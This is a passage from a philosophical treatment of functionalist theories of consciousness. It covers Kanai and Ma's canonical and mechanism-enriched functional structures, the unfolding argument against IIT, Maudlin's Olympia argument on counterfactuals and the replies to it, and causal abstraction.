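A functionalist can avoid the problem by stipulating a precise test, such as weak bisimulation or isomorphism, since the argument of Blass and colleagues concerns only the intuitive notion of an algorithm. But the choice of test affects what functionalism claims. Under isomorphism with fixed labels, two people's brains will almost certainly never count as the same, so the theory will rarely imply that two systems share an experience. Under extensional equivalence, functionalism becomes behaviourism. Weak bisimulation lies between these, but the functionalist has to say which changes are visible, and that choice determines whether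 Smallest-first and Largest-last count as the same.

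## Defining a functional state by what it could do next

Any test of whether two programs are the same depends on which changes are visible. *Canonical Functionalism* is a May 2026 preprint by Kanai and Ma, who also separated labels, partitions and grain. They start by assuming that someone has specified which inputs a system can receive and which outputs count, and they derive everything else from that. They define a functional state by how the system would respond from then on to every possible sequence of inputs.

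Their example is a lift controller. When the doors are open at floor 3 and someone is waiting at floor 7, the close button shuts the doors, the alarm button starts emergency mode, and the lift will go up next. The controller might consist of relays or software, and it might store the waiting request in either of two memory registers. If no sequence of button presses could ever reveal which register it used, the two physical states are the same functional state.

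### Merging states that no input can separate

Kanai and Ma describe a system as a machine with four ingredients:

*S* = (*X*, *x*₀, δ, *o*)

*X* is the set of internal states and *x*₀ is the starting state. The transition function δ gives the next state for each state and input, and *o* gives the output in each state. Write δ\*(*x*, *w*) for the state that the machine reaches from *x* after a finite list of inputs *w*. The future behaviour of *x* is the rule that gives the output after each such list:

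*b*ₓ(*w*) = *o*(δ\*(*x*, *w*))

Two states are equivalent if they have the same future behaviour for every list *w*. This includes the empty list, so equivalent states must have the same current output. To get the canonical functional structure, Can(*S*), we discard the states that the machine can't reach from *x*₀ and merge the equivalent ones, which gives what mathematicians call a quotient.

Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a machine that starts in state *a* and reports whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s.

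| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | even | even | odd | odd |
| Next state on input 0 | *b* | *a* | *d* | *c* |
| Next state on input 1 | *c* | *d* | *a* | *b* |

The inputs 1, 0, 1 take the machine from *a* through *c* and *d* to *b*, and it shows even, odd, odd, even. If it had started in *b*, it would have gone through *d* and *c* to *a* and shown the same outputs. No other list separates *a* from *b* either. Group the states by output, as {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}. Input 0 keeps the machine in its group and input 1 moves it to the other group, whichever member it is in. The outputs therefore never diverge, and the four states reduce to two:

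| | {*a*, *b*} | {*c*, *d*} |
|---|---|---|
| Output | even | odd |
| Next state on input 0 | {*a*, *b*} | {*c*, *d*} |
| Next state on input 1 | {*c*, *d*} | {*a*, *b*} |

After merging, each state and input still determine a single next state. Suppose *x* and *y* were equivalent, but input *i* took them to states that some list *w* could separate. Then *i* followed by *w* would separate *x* from *y*, so they would not be equivalent.

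For deterministic machines, this equivalence is the same as bisimulation when only the outputs are visible. The Coke machine with a duplicate of S1 would also reduce to the original two states.

### Why there is only one answer

The main theorem of the May paper is that two machines with the same possible inputs and outputs have isomorphic canonical structures if they have the same complete behaviour. A machine's complete behaviour is its output after every possible list of inputs from the start.

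The proof defines each state by the machine's residual behaviour, meaning how it would respond to further inputs. Let *B*(*u*) be the output after the input list *u*. The residual behaviour after *u* is the rule *Bᵤ*(*v*) = *B*(*uv*), which gives the output after any further list *v*. In the parity machine, *B*(*u*) is "even" when *u* contains an even number of 1s. After the list 1, 0, the residual behaviour is to show "odd" if *v* contains an even number of 1s and "even" otherwise. The parity machine has only two residual behaviours, however long *u* is.

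We can match each reachable state to the residual behaviour of any list that leads to it, because all lists that lead to the same state leave the same residual behaviour. Two states match the same residual behaviour exactly when they are equivalent, so the merged states correspond one to one with the residual behaviours. We can derive the residual behaviours from *B* alone, so any other machine with the same *B* gives the same set.

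Kanai and Ma do not claim that the mathematics is new. John Myhill and Anil Nerode used the same kind of grouping in the 1950s to find the smallest automaton that recognises a given set of strings. Computational mechanics later introduced a similar idea, the causal state, which groups together all past histories of a random process that give the same probabilities for its future. Causal states come from observed histories, whereas Kanai and Ma start with a working system and consider inputs that it may never receive. Their contribution is to propose that functionalist theories of consciousness should be about Can(*S*).

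This improves the definition because, once the interface is fixed, the construction provides both an abstraction map and a test for sameness. The map *g* sends each physical state to its future behaviour, and two descriptions are the same if they are isomorphic. Nobody has to judge whether it is more natural to group a machine's states by the angle of a lever or by dust. The definition also avoids the problem of Putnam's rock. If the only output is whether the rock is lying still, and it lies still under every input on the list, it has a single canonical state, whatever radiation does to its interior.

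### Lookup tables and unfolded networks

The theorem also makes the definition hard to distinguish from behaviourism. Canonical functionalism says that consciousness depends only on the canonical structure and the system's current place in it. Since complete input-output behaviour fixes both, consciousness depends only on input-output behaviour. This is the behaviourist formula from the discussion of Marr's levels. Kanai and Ma reject the label "behaviourism" because they count what a system would do under every possible input, not only what it actually does. But behaviourists who identify mental states with dispositions to behave also count what a system would do.

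One departure board sorts its list by running selection sort, and another looks up the sorted list in a table. If both show nothing until the finished list appears, and take equally long, they are canonically the same. If the lookup is faster and waiting counts as an input, they differ, but building a delay into the faster board would remove the difference.

Kanai and Ma accept this consequence. They note that a simple table from current inputs to current outputs has no memory, so it usually won't match a system that has one. A table with an entry for every possible history, and a rule for moving from one entry to the next, would match. The same reasoning applies to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. If the room as a whole had the canonical structure of someone who understands Chinese, a canonical functionalist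 could not deny that it understands on the grounds that it is "only a rulebook". Kanai and Ma don't endorse the claim that such tables are conscious, but they say that anyone who rejects it must name a further property that matters.

Theories that mention internal mechanisms can still have this problem. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out that a global workspace can be a purely functional construct, in which case a giant lookup table could implement one. The paper then asks what behaviour would show that a table does so.

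Feedback raises a similar difficulty. In a recurrent network, a unit's activity can travel around a loop and affect the same unit later. We can remove the loops by giving each time step its own copy of the units. This is called unfolding, and it produces a feedforward network, in which signals only move forward. In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used this against theories that identify consciousness with causal structure, such as IIT. On these theories, a feedforward system is never conscious, yet an unfolded copy of a conscious network would give the same reports about its experience. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science.

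*Consciousness* (2014), which defends IIT, notes that the feedforward copy is equivalent only for computations with a maximum number of time steps, and that it generally needs many more units. Within such a limit, the match can be exact even for noisy systems. The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feedforward chain. Their input-output probabilities are identical at the delay with which they respond, but a version of IIT's measure is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. No number of tests that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. If researchers can also record one internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right mechanism.

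The three coin counters discussed earlier, from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), showed that even systems with isomorphic state tables can have different internal wiring. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) presents two circuits for a similar task, a tollbooth that opens after eight quarters. Both have three bits and eight states, but only one has feedback between the bits, because the circuits encode the eight states differently. In ordinary binary counting, for example, the lowest digit flips with every coin, and each higher digit depends only on itself and the digits below it. If the counter instead runs through 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100, the lowest digit and the other two depend on each other.

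Hanson and Walker use the tollbooth to pose a dilemma for IIT. If researchers infer experience from the cycle of eight states, they must infer the same experience for both circuits, and IIT is false because it assigns the circuits different values of Φ. If they infer it from the binary code, they are using the same facts as the theory, so no observation could contradict it. Hanson and Walker recommend that a theory ignore all differences below the level at which researchers infer experience. Canonical functionalism meets this requirement if researchers rely on behaviour. Ignoring internal differences is therefore an advantage for testing, although critics of lookup tables see it as a drawback.

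### Adding interventions and readouts inside the system

A month later, in another preprint, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) treated the May definition as a special case that probably misses mechanisms on which consciousness depends. Someone who thinks consciousness requires recurrence or self-monitoring can't express that view by referring only to the whole system's inputs and outputs.

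The new definition still identifies states by their possible futures, but it adds interventions on the system's parts and readouts of their values. A state's role is a rule covering every admissible combination of an intervention *a*, a sequence of inputs ω and a set of readouts *J*. For each combination, the rule gives the values *J* would show over time if someone carried out *a* while ω arrived. Two states are equivalent if they have the same role. Merging equivalent states gives the mechanism-enriched canonical structure, MCan. If the only interventions are ordinary inputs and the only readout is the system's output, MCan is the same as Can. In the five-level scheme of Chandaria and colleagues, this change moves functionalism from the computational level towards the level of intrinsic causal structure.

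### One device built in three ways

Kanai and Ma test the idea on a device with two binary variables, *x* and *y*, and a binary input *u*. A prime marks the value at the next step:

*x*′ = *y*  and  *y*′ = *x* ⊕ *u*

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The output is *x*. If the input is always 1, these are the rules for the two connected switches in the discussion of separate parts. Starting with both variables at 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1 produce the following:

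| Time | *x* (output) | *y* | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | – |

We can build the device in three ways. The recurrent version has one register for *x* and one for *y* and overwrites both at every step. The unfolded version has a separate node for each variable at each time and computes each node once. The table version stores an output for every list of inputs. All three show 0, 0, 1, 0 when they receive 1, 0, 1, and they agree on every other list of up to three inputs.

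| | Recurrent | Unfolded | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts for up to 3 inputs | 2 registers | 8 nodes | 15 entries |
| Parts for up to 20 inputs | 2 registers | 42 nodes | 2,097,151 entries |
| How to hold *y* at 1 | Fix one register | Fix a separate node for each time | No part corresponds to *y* |

Suppose we hold *y* at 1 from time 1 onwards. In the recurrent version, the outputs become 0, 0, 1, 1. In the unfolded version, fixing the node for *y* at time 1 changes nothing because its value is already 1. To get the same effect, we must also fix the nodes for later times. In the table, changing a stored output alters only that answer, whereas changing *x* in the recurrent version also changes the output two steps later. Kanai and Ma conclude that we can't match the interventions and readouts of the three versions one to one while preserving their effects, so the versions differ in MCan.

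Their claim that all three have the same Can needs a qualification. The theorem requires agreement on every finite list, but an unfolded copy built for three inputs cannot process a fourth, so the two versions are equivalent only if the interface excludes longer lists. Such a limit can undermine the definition, because the argument that merging is consistent depends on extending a list by one input. For instance, if we compared only present outputs, we would merge the states (0, 0) and (0, 1), although their next outputs always differ.

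The contrast in MCan also depends on what counts as one intervention. The table needs a pointer to keep its place, and after the first input, 1, the pointer is at the entry for the list "1". If we move it to the entry for the list "0", the table will continue as the recurrent version would if someone had set *y* to 0. Fixing all the later copies of *y* in the unfolded version could likewise count as a single intervention with many parts. Kanai and Ma exclude these matches because neither version has one stable component that plays the role of *y*. Requiring such a component is reasonable, and much like Chalmers's requirement of separate physical parts, but it relies on a judgement about what counts as a component.

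### Intrinsic partitions and the preservation theorem

To prevent an observer from inventing suitable components, Kanai and Ma require an intrinsic partition, which is a grouping of physical states that meets five conditions:

1. Physical causes inside the system's boundary carry out the transitions between groups.
2. Admissible interventions change these transitions and the readouts in systematic, lawlike ways.
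3. The structure stays the same when we rename the variables without changing their relations.
4. What makes each group a distinct state is its causal role, not its meaning for an observer.
5. The present group, the intervention and the coming inputs together determine the next group.

The fifth condition excludes some simple groupings. We can't group the states of the two-variable device by *x* alone, because (0, 0) and (0, 1) would be in the same group but lead to different values of *x*. But grouping them by whether *x* and *y* match works for ordinary inputs, because input 0 preserves the match or mismatch and input 1 reverses it, as in the parity machine.

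With such partitions, a physical system *M* can realise the organisation of another system *B*, such as a brain. Their states, inputs, interventions and readouts must match one-to-one. *M* must physically carry out the transitions, and corresponding states must lead to corresponding states and readouts under every admissible intervention and input, including those that never occur. *M* must also include counterparts of everything inside *B*'s boundary, which may extend to the body and surroundings. The parts of *M* that support possibilities that are never used must still contribute to what actually happens. Kanai and Ma use this requirement to answer Maudlin.

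Realisation differs from simulation in the everyday sense. A weather model simulates a storm because people interpret its numbers as pressures and temperatures. A film of a brain doesn't realise the brain's organisation because it can't respond to interventions, and a file listing the brain's connections doesn't because nothing in it runs. A computer simulation of a brain might or might not realise that organisation, depending on its own causal organisation. Realisation also doesn't require duplication, since *M* can be made of different material.

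By the preservation theorem, if *M* realises *B* in this sense, and a property *Q*, such as being conscious, depends only on this kind of organisation, then *M* has *Q* if *B* does. Let *K*(*P*) be the organisation of a system *P* under the chosen partition. The assumption about *Q* is that *Q*(*P*) = *F*(*K*(*P*)) for some rule *F* that gives the same result for isomorphic organisations. If *M* realises *B*, then *K*(*M*) and *K*(*B*) are isomorphic, so *Q*(*M*) = *Q*(*B*).

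Kanai and Ma say that the theorem "follows almost immediately from the definitions" and that they intended this. The theorem gives no independent reason to believe that consciousness depends on organisation. But it does show that "it's only a simulation" does not refute someone who accepts that assumption. A critic has to reject the assumption or identify a relevant structure that the simulation lacks.

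The repair also brings back the problem of testing. Kanai and Ma reply that the unfolding argument shows only that the recurrent and unfolded versions have the same input-output behaviour, whereas their theory also considers internal mechanisms. The theory can therefore treat the two versions differently, but the reply doesn't show how anyone could find out whether it should. The recordings by He and colleagues can show which mechanism is present, but they don't settle whether that mechanism is conscious. Critics of the unfolding argument say that measurements of brain activity can be legitimate evidence alongside behaviour and reports. If they are right, the repair may be testable, though researchers would still need a reason to treat a given kind of activity as evidence of experience.

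### Choosing the interface and the boundary

Both definitions require an interface, but neither specifies one. In the two-variable device, the number of states in Can depends on which output is chosen. If the output is *x*, all four states are distinguishable and Can has four states. If the output is whether *x* and *y* differ, Can has only two, and the device is a parity machine. An engineer could connect a display to either output without changing the rules for *x* and *y*. Nothing in the device determines which of these is its real output, and QRI makes the same point about physical systems generally.

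In extreme cases, the interface alone determines what counts as functional equivalence. If the output is the system's complete physical state, no two states merge, and functional equivalence requires physical equivalence. If the output never varies, all states merge, and every system that shares the interface is equivalent. Kanai and Ma acknowledge in the May paper that different interfaces can give different canonical structures. In their view, the substantive commitments of a theory of consciousness lie in its choice of interface.

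It is not obvious what should count as an input to a brain. The inputs could be light on the retina, spikes in the optic nerve, or both. An anaesthetic also affects what the brain does next. If anaesthetics count as inputs, a silicon copy must respond to corresponding inputs in corresponding ways. If they don't, the definition leaves out one of the most reliable ways of changing consciousness. This is a version of an old dilemma for functionalism. Describing inputs specifically rules out mental states in creatures unlike us, while describing them abstractly attributes mental states to systems such as the economy of Bolivia.

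The May theorem compares only systems with the same inputs and outputs, so it can't compare a human with an octopus until someone matches their senses and movements. The June definition instead allows inputs and outputs to be matched one-to-one, but this makes it more permissive. It appears to allow us to reverse the labels on a gate's output while keeping those on its inputs, so an AND gate would realise the organisation of a NAND gate.

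Adding internal interventions increases the number of choices, because whether a partition is intrinsic to the system depends on which interventions are admissible. The partition that records only whether *x* and *y* match remains intrinsic if someone can flip *y*, because flipping *y* always turns a match into a mismatch and vice versa. It is no longer intrinsic if someone can set *y* to 1. This turns (0, 0) into a mismatch but leaves (1, 1) unchanged, although both states started in the same group.

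Kanai and Ma define admissible interventions as those that belong to the system's "physical organization and dynamical regime". They say that a theory of consciousness can help us discover the right partition but doesn't make it intrinsic. The companion paper by Ma and Kanai more cautiously leaves the partition to theorists, who must decide, for instance, whether to allow the use of light to control neurons (optogenetic stimulation) or only natural disturbances. Kanai and Ma's definition doesn't settle whether optogenetic stimulation is admissible, because neurons respond to it in lawlike ways, but usually only after researchers have modified them to be sensitive to light.

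Whether a standard chatbot retains anything from earlier exchanges depends on where we draw its boundary. According to Ma and Kanai, the activity inside its network is transient, and anything that persists is usually in the stored conversation, external memory or the network's fixed weights. If the boundary contains only the network, and the whole conversation arrives as a new input each time, nothing from earlier exchanges remains inside between replies. If the boundary includes the stored conversation, the system has a memory that changes with every exchange. The June definition requires a copy to include everything within the original's boundary, but someone must already have specified the interface that sets that boundary.

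Ma and Kanai's point that experiments can count against a partition applies here too. Theories that locate consciousness in the back of the cortex make different predictions from theories that emphasise the prefrontal cortex, and experiments can favour one of them. This is a good reason not to call the choices arbitrary. But evidence about a system's dynamics can't always settle them. Both outputs of the two-variable device yield correct predictions under every input, so testing those predictions can't show which output to use. For that, we need evidence about which one matters to consciousness and a theory of how to interpret that evidence. By the standard of rigour used here, the definition is therefore rigorous only after someone has fixed the interface.

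### From small machines to brains

The formal results also apply only to a limited class of systems. The May theorem covers deterministic machines that receive inputs one at a time. The June paper restricts its constructions to systems with finitely many states, discrete time and deterministic transitions. It says it has not shown that they extend to continuous time or random transitions, and it describes brains as noisy, continuous, plastic and partly random.

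For a small machine, we can cover "every possible list of inputs" by testing only the short ones. If we know that an unfamiliar device has at most four states, we can find out whether it behaves like our two-variable device by trying every list of up to six inputs, restarting it each time. This works because if two machines with at most four states each ever differ, they differ on some list of six or fewer inputs. But we have to know the maximum number of states and be able to return the device to its starting state, and neither is feasible when we are testing a person.

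Exact equivalence is also too strict to group many brain states together. If a memory would change even one answer a person gives twenty years from now, that person is already in a different canonical state than they would be without it. As with isomorphism, two actual people will therefore hardly ever count as being in the same state. The complete lookup table does count as equivalent to the system it copies, because it is built to match.

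Chance makes this worse, because if we replace each output with a probability, as in a causal state, two states have to agree on every probability exactly to count as the same. Kanai and Ma expect real applications to use approximate versions, and they prove an approximate preservation theorem on the assumption that small changes in organisation make only small differences to consciousness. But approximate agreement isn't enough to determine which states to merge. Suppose we treat two states as the same if their probabilities never differ by more than 0.01. A state that always gives a probability of 0.500 then matches one that always gives 0.508, which matches one that always gives 0.516, but the first doesn't match the third. As in the chain from mergesort to insertion sort, the relation isn't transitive, so there is no quotient until we add a rule for where each group ends.

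## Whether unused possibilities can matter

Kanai and Ma's two definitions describe a state partly by how it would respond to inputs that never arrive. According to QRI, any theory of consciousness has problems whether or not it takes such counterfactual behaviour into account.

If counterfactual behaviour doesn't matter, a single run contains too little information to determine which computation took place. Suppose the two-input gate receives 5 volts on both inputs, outputs 5 volts and is never used again. Even if we agree that 5 volts means true, the run fits every function that returns true when both inputs are true. Eight of the 16 possible functions do, including AND, OR and the function that always returns true. Putnam's rock is the extreme case. Chalmers tried to exclude it by requiring the right transition for every entry in the table, whether or not the run uses that entry.

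If counterfactual behaviour does matter, whether a system is in pain now can depend on events that never happen. Maudlin (1989) used this in *Computation and Consciousness* to argue that no computational theory of consciousness can succeed. His argument presupposes that suitable conditions on counterfactuals prevent rocks from counting as computing everything. Klein (2018) points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that the argument doesn't rely on such rocks.

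### The laziest machine that runs the program

Maudlin considers three claims:

1. Sufficiency: for any conscious state, such as a toothache, there is a program and a starting tape such that any machine running that program on that tape has the state while it does so.
2. Necessity: a system can have the state only if it carries out some nontrivial computation.
3. Supervenience: two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over some period have the same experiences, if any, during that period.

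To show that these claims conflict, he asks how little a machine could do and still run the program. He starts with an ordinary computer called Klara, which he imagines as clockwork, though it could be made of anything. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty.

A program for three troughs is enough to show the construction. It counts the full troughs from left to right and changes each trough to show whether the count so far is odd (full) or even (empty). If the troughs start out full, empty and full, Klara does the following:

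| Trough | State on arrival | Contents | What Klara does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | full | leaves it full | odd |
| 2 | odd | empty | fills it | odd |
| 3 | odd | full | empties it | even |

Maudlin then replaces Klara with an armature that travels from left to right. It passes over trough 1, pours water into trough 2 and knocks open the drain of trough 3. For a program that jumps around the tape, Maudlin first puts the troughs in the order the program visits them. If the program visits a trough twice, he adds a second trough and connects the two with a pipe.

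The armature has the same effect on these troughs as Klara does, but it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. If trough 2 had started full, Klara would have left the row full, empty, full, while the armature would have left it full, full, empty. The armature is therefore not running the program. At most it computes something trivial, so by the necessity claim it has no experiences.

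The last step adds the missing counterfactuals. A copy of Klara stands beside each trough, and a wooden wedge holds it motionless in the state listed in the table. A chain runs from the wedge to a float in the trough, and a latch holds the float at the level for the original contents. When the armature arrives, it opens the latch. If the water is at that level, the float stays still. Otherwise the float moves and pulls out the wedge, that copy of Klara takes over, and another chain stops the armature. One more copy stands at the end to continue the program after the armature has finished.

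Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia. Its abstraction map combines different kinds of physical state. Olympia is in the state "odd" if a released copy of Klara is in that state, or if the armature is running over trough 2 or 3. With this map, Olympia makes the right transitions for all eight possible starting contents, so it runs the program.

When the machine runs on the original contents, however, the copies never move and the chains hang slack. Suppose we build an Olympia for a program that is supposed to produce a toothache. By the sufficiency claim, Olympia has a toothache, and by the necessity claim, the armature alone does not. But the same activity takes place with and without the copies, so by the supervenience claim the experience cannot differ.

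Maudlin also considers smaller changes, since removing so much machinery might seem bound to change something. In one, a thin strip of metal hangs between the gears of each copy without touching them. The gears would jam if a wedge came out, so Olympia no longer runs the program, but on the original contents every part still moves exactly as before. In another, the chains rust until they are too weak to pull out a wedge. On the computational theory, the toothache stops when the chains become that weak, although the machine's movements do not change.

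### Why experience should depend on activity

This argument depends mainly on the supervenience claim. Maudlin defends it by pointing out that experiences happen at particular times and that stimulating a brain at a given time produces experiences at that time. A pain exists only while someone feels it, so it seems that only the system's activity during that time should determine whether the pain occurs.

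A computationalist might answer that a difference in counterfactuals is itself a difference in activity. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path and physicists would explain the path in the same way, even though a different launch would now have a different result. In a real machine, a distant pin does exert a minute gravitational pull, but this gives a functionalist little support because an abstract description leaves out such effects on purpose.

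He also applies the argument to brains. Imagine two recordings of every neuron in a person's brain that match exactly. Between the recordings, someone cut a synapse that took no part in the activity either time. A computationalist would have to allow that the person may have been conscious during the first recording but not the second.

This creates a conflict for a definition that uses an abstract description *D*. With the strips of metal in place, Olympia has the same activity but a different machine table. If *D* includes the whole table, experience cannot depend on activity alone. If *D* includes only the entries the run uses, we no longer know which program is running.

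According to Bartlett's *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* (2012), Bishop argued in 2002, much as Maudlin had, that the requirement that rules out computation by rocks and pails of water conflicts with the idea that experience depends on activity.

### Making the input an active cause

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, replies that Olympia does not compute on the run in question. In a computation, the input must be an active cause of what the system does. In Olympia, the water keeps the floats still but doesn't drive the armature. Olympia therefore lacks the toothache with or without the copies, and the three claims no longer conflict.

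The condition is plausible, but a small change to the machine seems to satisfy it. Suppose a float at the expected level presses a switch that sends the armature to the next trough. The contents of each trough now help cause the next step. But the copies of Klara are still idle, and the strips of metal still disable them without changing any movement.

Barnes could require more of the input, for instance that different contents would have caused different movements. But that condition is again about unused possibilities, and the copies of Klara make it true.

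On this approach, *D* would have to record both the transitions and how the input actually brought about the output. *Conscious Computations* suggests that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. If a computation is only the movement from input to output that takes place, the copies are not part of it. This avoids the conflict over Olympia, but the gate's single run is still compatible with eight functions.

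### Dispositions of the parts that act

The other well-known reply, which Colin Klein made in 2008, relies on dispositions. A vase is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its atomic structure seems to be what makes it fragile. Similarly, the gate's present transistors can make it true that the output would have been 0 volts if one input had been at 0. A theory can therefore count such facts without implying that imaginary events affect the present.

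This alone doesn't answer Maudlin, who agrees that counterfactuals depend on a system's whole physical state. The slack chains and motionless gears are also part of Olympia's present structure, but he objects that they do nothing.

Klein therefore ties computation to changes in the material that carries it out. On his account, a system can implement a program running on some inputs even if it can't handle all the others, so it needs no extra machinery for them. Olympia's copies of Klara then make no difference. A cut synapse need not matter either, if the neurons that take part in the activity keep their own dispositions.

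This makes it harder to say when two systems have the same abstract description. If we put strips of metal into Olympia's copies one at a time, starting with the copy at trough 3, the number of starting contents Olympia can handle falls from eight to seven, then five, then one. If we count two machines as the same when they agree on every input both can handle, the relation isn't transitive, as with the sorting programs. A machine that handles only the original contents would match two machines that respond differently to some other contents, and those two would not match each other. Comparing the machines only on the present input would make the relation transitive, but then the gate could be computing any of the eight functions.

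Klein's account can avoid this only if the dispositions of the active parts determine the program. Whether they do depends on how we divide the system into parts and how much we include in each part's intrinsic nature. Bartlett argues that Klein's attempt to save computational theories from Maudlin and Bishop fails.

### Denying that only activity matters

A computationalist can also reject the supervenience claim, as *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) does. Its example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells whose next states depend on their neighbours. Suppose the automaton runs on electronic switches lying in a random heap, with many extra wires carrying unrelated signals. Someone who only watched the switches turn on and off would learn little about the automaton. To identify it, they would have to trace which switches affect which others.

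The example supports the view that computation involves more than activity, but Maudlin accepts that, and the dispute is over whether consciousness does too. The paper's treatment of replays is more useful. It doesn't require a machine to handle every input correctly, since it allows that a machine that "derails" on the wrong input may still compute something. But it holds that a machine that merely replays the right activity, without checking for derailment at each step, cannot be conscious. A check that never finds an error can be idle, however, so the same question arises about a strip of metal that would have stopped the check from working.

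Anaesthesia would be evidence against the supervenience claim if it removed consciousness only by disabling idle mechanisms. How inhaled anaesthetics work is still partly a puzzle, and Klein notes that even xenon, a chemically inert gas, can remove consciousness at high concentrations, but anaesthetics do change which neurons fire and when. To test the claim, we would need a case in which someone lost consciousness while their neural activity stayed exactly the same. Their words and movements would also stay the same, so no report made at the time could reveal the loss.

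Denial is the simplest answer for the definition, because *D* can keep the whole table and functionalism needs no revision. But it requires accepting that an untouched strip of metal can end a toothache. An illusionist may find this no stranger than the fact that, if two smoke alarms stay silent all night and one has a flat battery, only the other was monitoring the room. A realist has to believe that a difference of this kind can also determine whether anyone was in pain.

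### Requiring the unused branches to run through active parts

Maudlin thought that if a mind requires a certain program, the system's physical activity must directly support the program's counterfactuals. In Olympia, one set of parts carries out the activity and another supports the counterfactuals. He did not conclude that counterfactuals are irrelevant to the mind, or that only living tissue can be conscious.

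Kanai and Ma similarly require the parts that carry unused branches to be "load-bearing" in what actually happens. In their example, the recurrent version of the device with two binary variables, the register for *y* is active at every step and would also carry the change if someone set *y* to a different value. Disconnected backup machinery doesn't count. They cite Olympia's armature as an idle part, but in Maudlin's machine the armature performs every step and the copies of Klara are idle.

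The condition is attractive, but it's unclear how it applies to neurons that happen to be silent. Kanai and Ma describe an idle part as one whose removal would leave the present dynamics unchanged. Over a short enough period, many silent neurons would probably meet that description. Even a neuron that normally inhibits another, and so seems to contribute by staying silent, would meet it, because removing the neuron would have the same effect as its silence. If such neurons don't count, the counterfactual structure relevant to experience changes from one moment to the next as different neurons fall silent.

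If we instead treat silence as a value that other neurons use, like a 0 in a register, then a slack chain could have the value "do not release" in the same sense. Real neurons maintain a voltage and receive signals even when they aren't firing, so they are active at a finer level of detail, but at that level the float resting on the water is active too.

The departure board has the same problem. If the trains arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, selection sort compares the numbers but never swaps any. If a separate circuit performs the swaps, it is idle on this input, and we could remove it without changing the run. But if we leave idle circuits out of our description, the board has the organisation of selection sort when its list is 3, 1, 4, 2 and lacks it when the list is already in order. Counting the comparing and swapping circuits as one component avoids this problem, but we would have to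 justify that division.

Kanai and Ma say that the condition follows from their definition of an intrinsic partition, because idle parts fail the clauses on intervention and relabelling. But the copies of Klara seem to satisfy both. If we fill trough 2 before the armature arrives, the copy beside that trough takes over in a regular, predictable way, and renaming the states doesn't affect this. The definition's other clauses don't require a part to be active on the actual run.

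Their theory may still exclude Olympia for a different reason. Klara has a single mechanism that holds the state "odd" or "even" throughout, whereas Olympia divides this role among the armature's positions and several copies of Klara, much as an unfolded network divides the role of *y* among many nodes. But the problem of unused possibilities doesn't depend on this design. Suppose Klara has a gear that turns only when trough 2 starts full, and we hang a strip of metal beside it. With the original contents in the troughs, Klara moves exactly as before. But it responds differently to an intervention on trough 2, so its mechanism-enriched structure also differs.

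To exclude such cases, the definition needs a clause about activity. It would then compare the organisation of particular runs rather than of whole systems. The clause would also have to specify a period of time, to determine whether a gear that is still now but turned a second ago counts as active.

### Possibilities in the laws of physics

QRI's own objection to counting counterfactuals rests on its dual-aspect monism, the view that consciousness and physical structure are two aspects of one thing. On this view, the laws that govern them should be closely coupled. QRI finds it hard to see how they could be if the laws of consciousness depend on counterfactuals, as they do in IIT, and the laws of physics don't.

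One reply is that physics does involve possibilities, since its equations describe what would follow from any initial state, not only the actual one. Dispositionalism goes further. Tugby (2013), in *Platonic Dispositionalism*, defines it as the view that natural properties are irreducibly dispositional. On this view, part of having an electron's charge is being disposed to repel other electrons, whether or not any are nearby. *Dispositions and Powers* discusses how such powers might explain the laws of nature.

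If dispositionalism is true, physical properties involve what would happen under other conditions. The view is controversial, and Coates's (2017) thesis, *Dispositional Essentialism and the Problem of Unmanifested Dispositions*, examines the difficulty that unexercised dispositions raise for one version of it. Even if dispositionalism is correct, it answers only part of the objection. QRI can accept that electrons have dispositions and still argue that what happens next depends on the actual state and the forces in it, and that a slack chain does not pull on a wedge merely because it would if a float moved.

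A functionalist could answer that consciousness belongs to Olympia as a whole, as fragility belongs to the whole vase. The idle copies would then be part of what is conscious, so they would not need to influence the armature. But dual-aspect monists also expect consciousness to have effects, and by construction the strips of metal change nothing that Olympia does on the original contents. Another problem is that dispositionalism attributes dispositions to every part of every object, including the rusting chains, so it gives us no way to choose which dispositions an abstract description should include.

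## Testing an abstraction by intervention

A functionalist who keeps the whole machine table in *D*, including unused entries, needs a way to check whether a system satisfies *D*. The theory of causal abstraction provides a test by specifying when a simpler causal model is true of whatever a more detailed one describes. A causal model is a list of variables with an equation for each, and an intervention replaces one or more of these equations with fixed values.

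Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, illustrate the need for such a test with a mistake from medicine. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some trials of diets that changed it found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL harms the heart while HDL protects it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can therefore produce the same total but have opposite effects on the heart. The total is a reasonable summary of a blood sample, but knowing how a diet changes it is not enough to predict the diet's effect on the heart.

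### Two routes to one prediction

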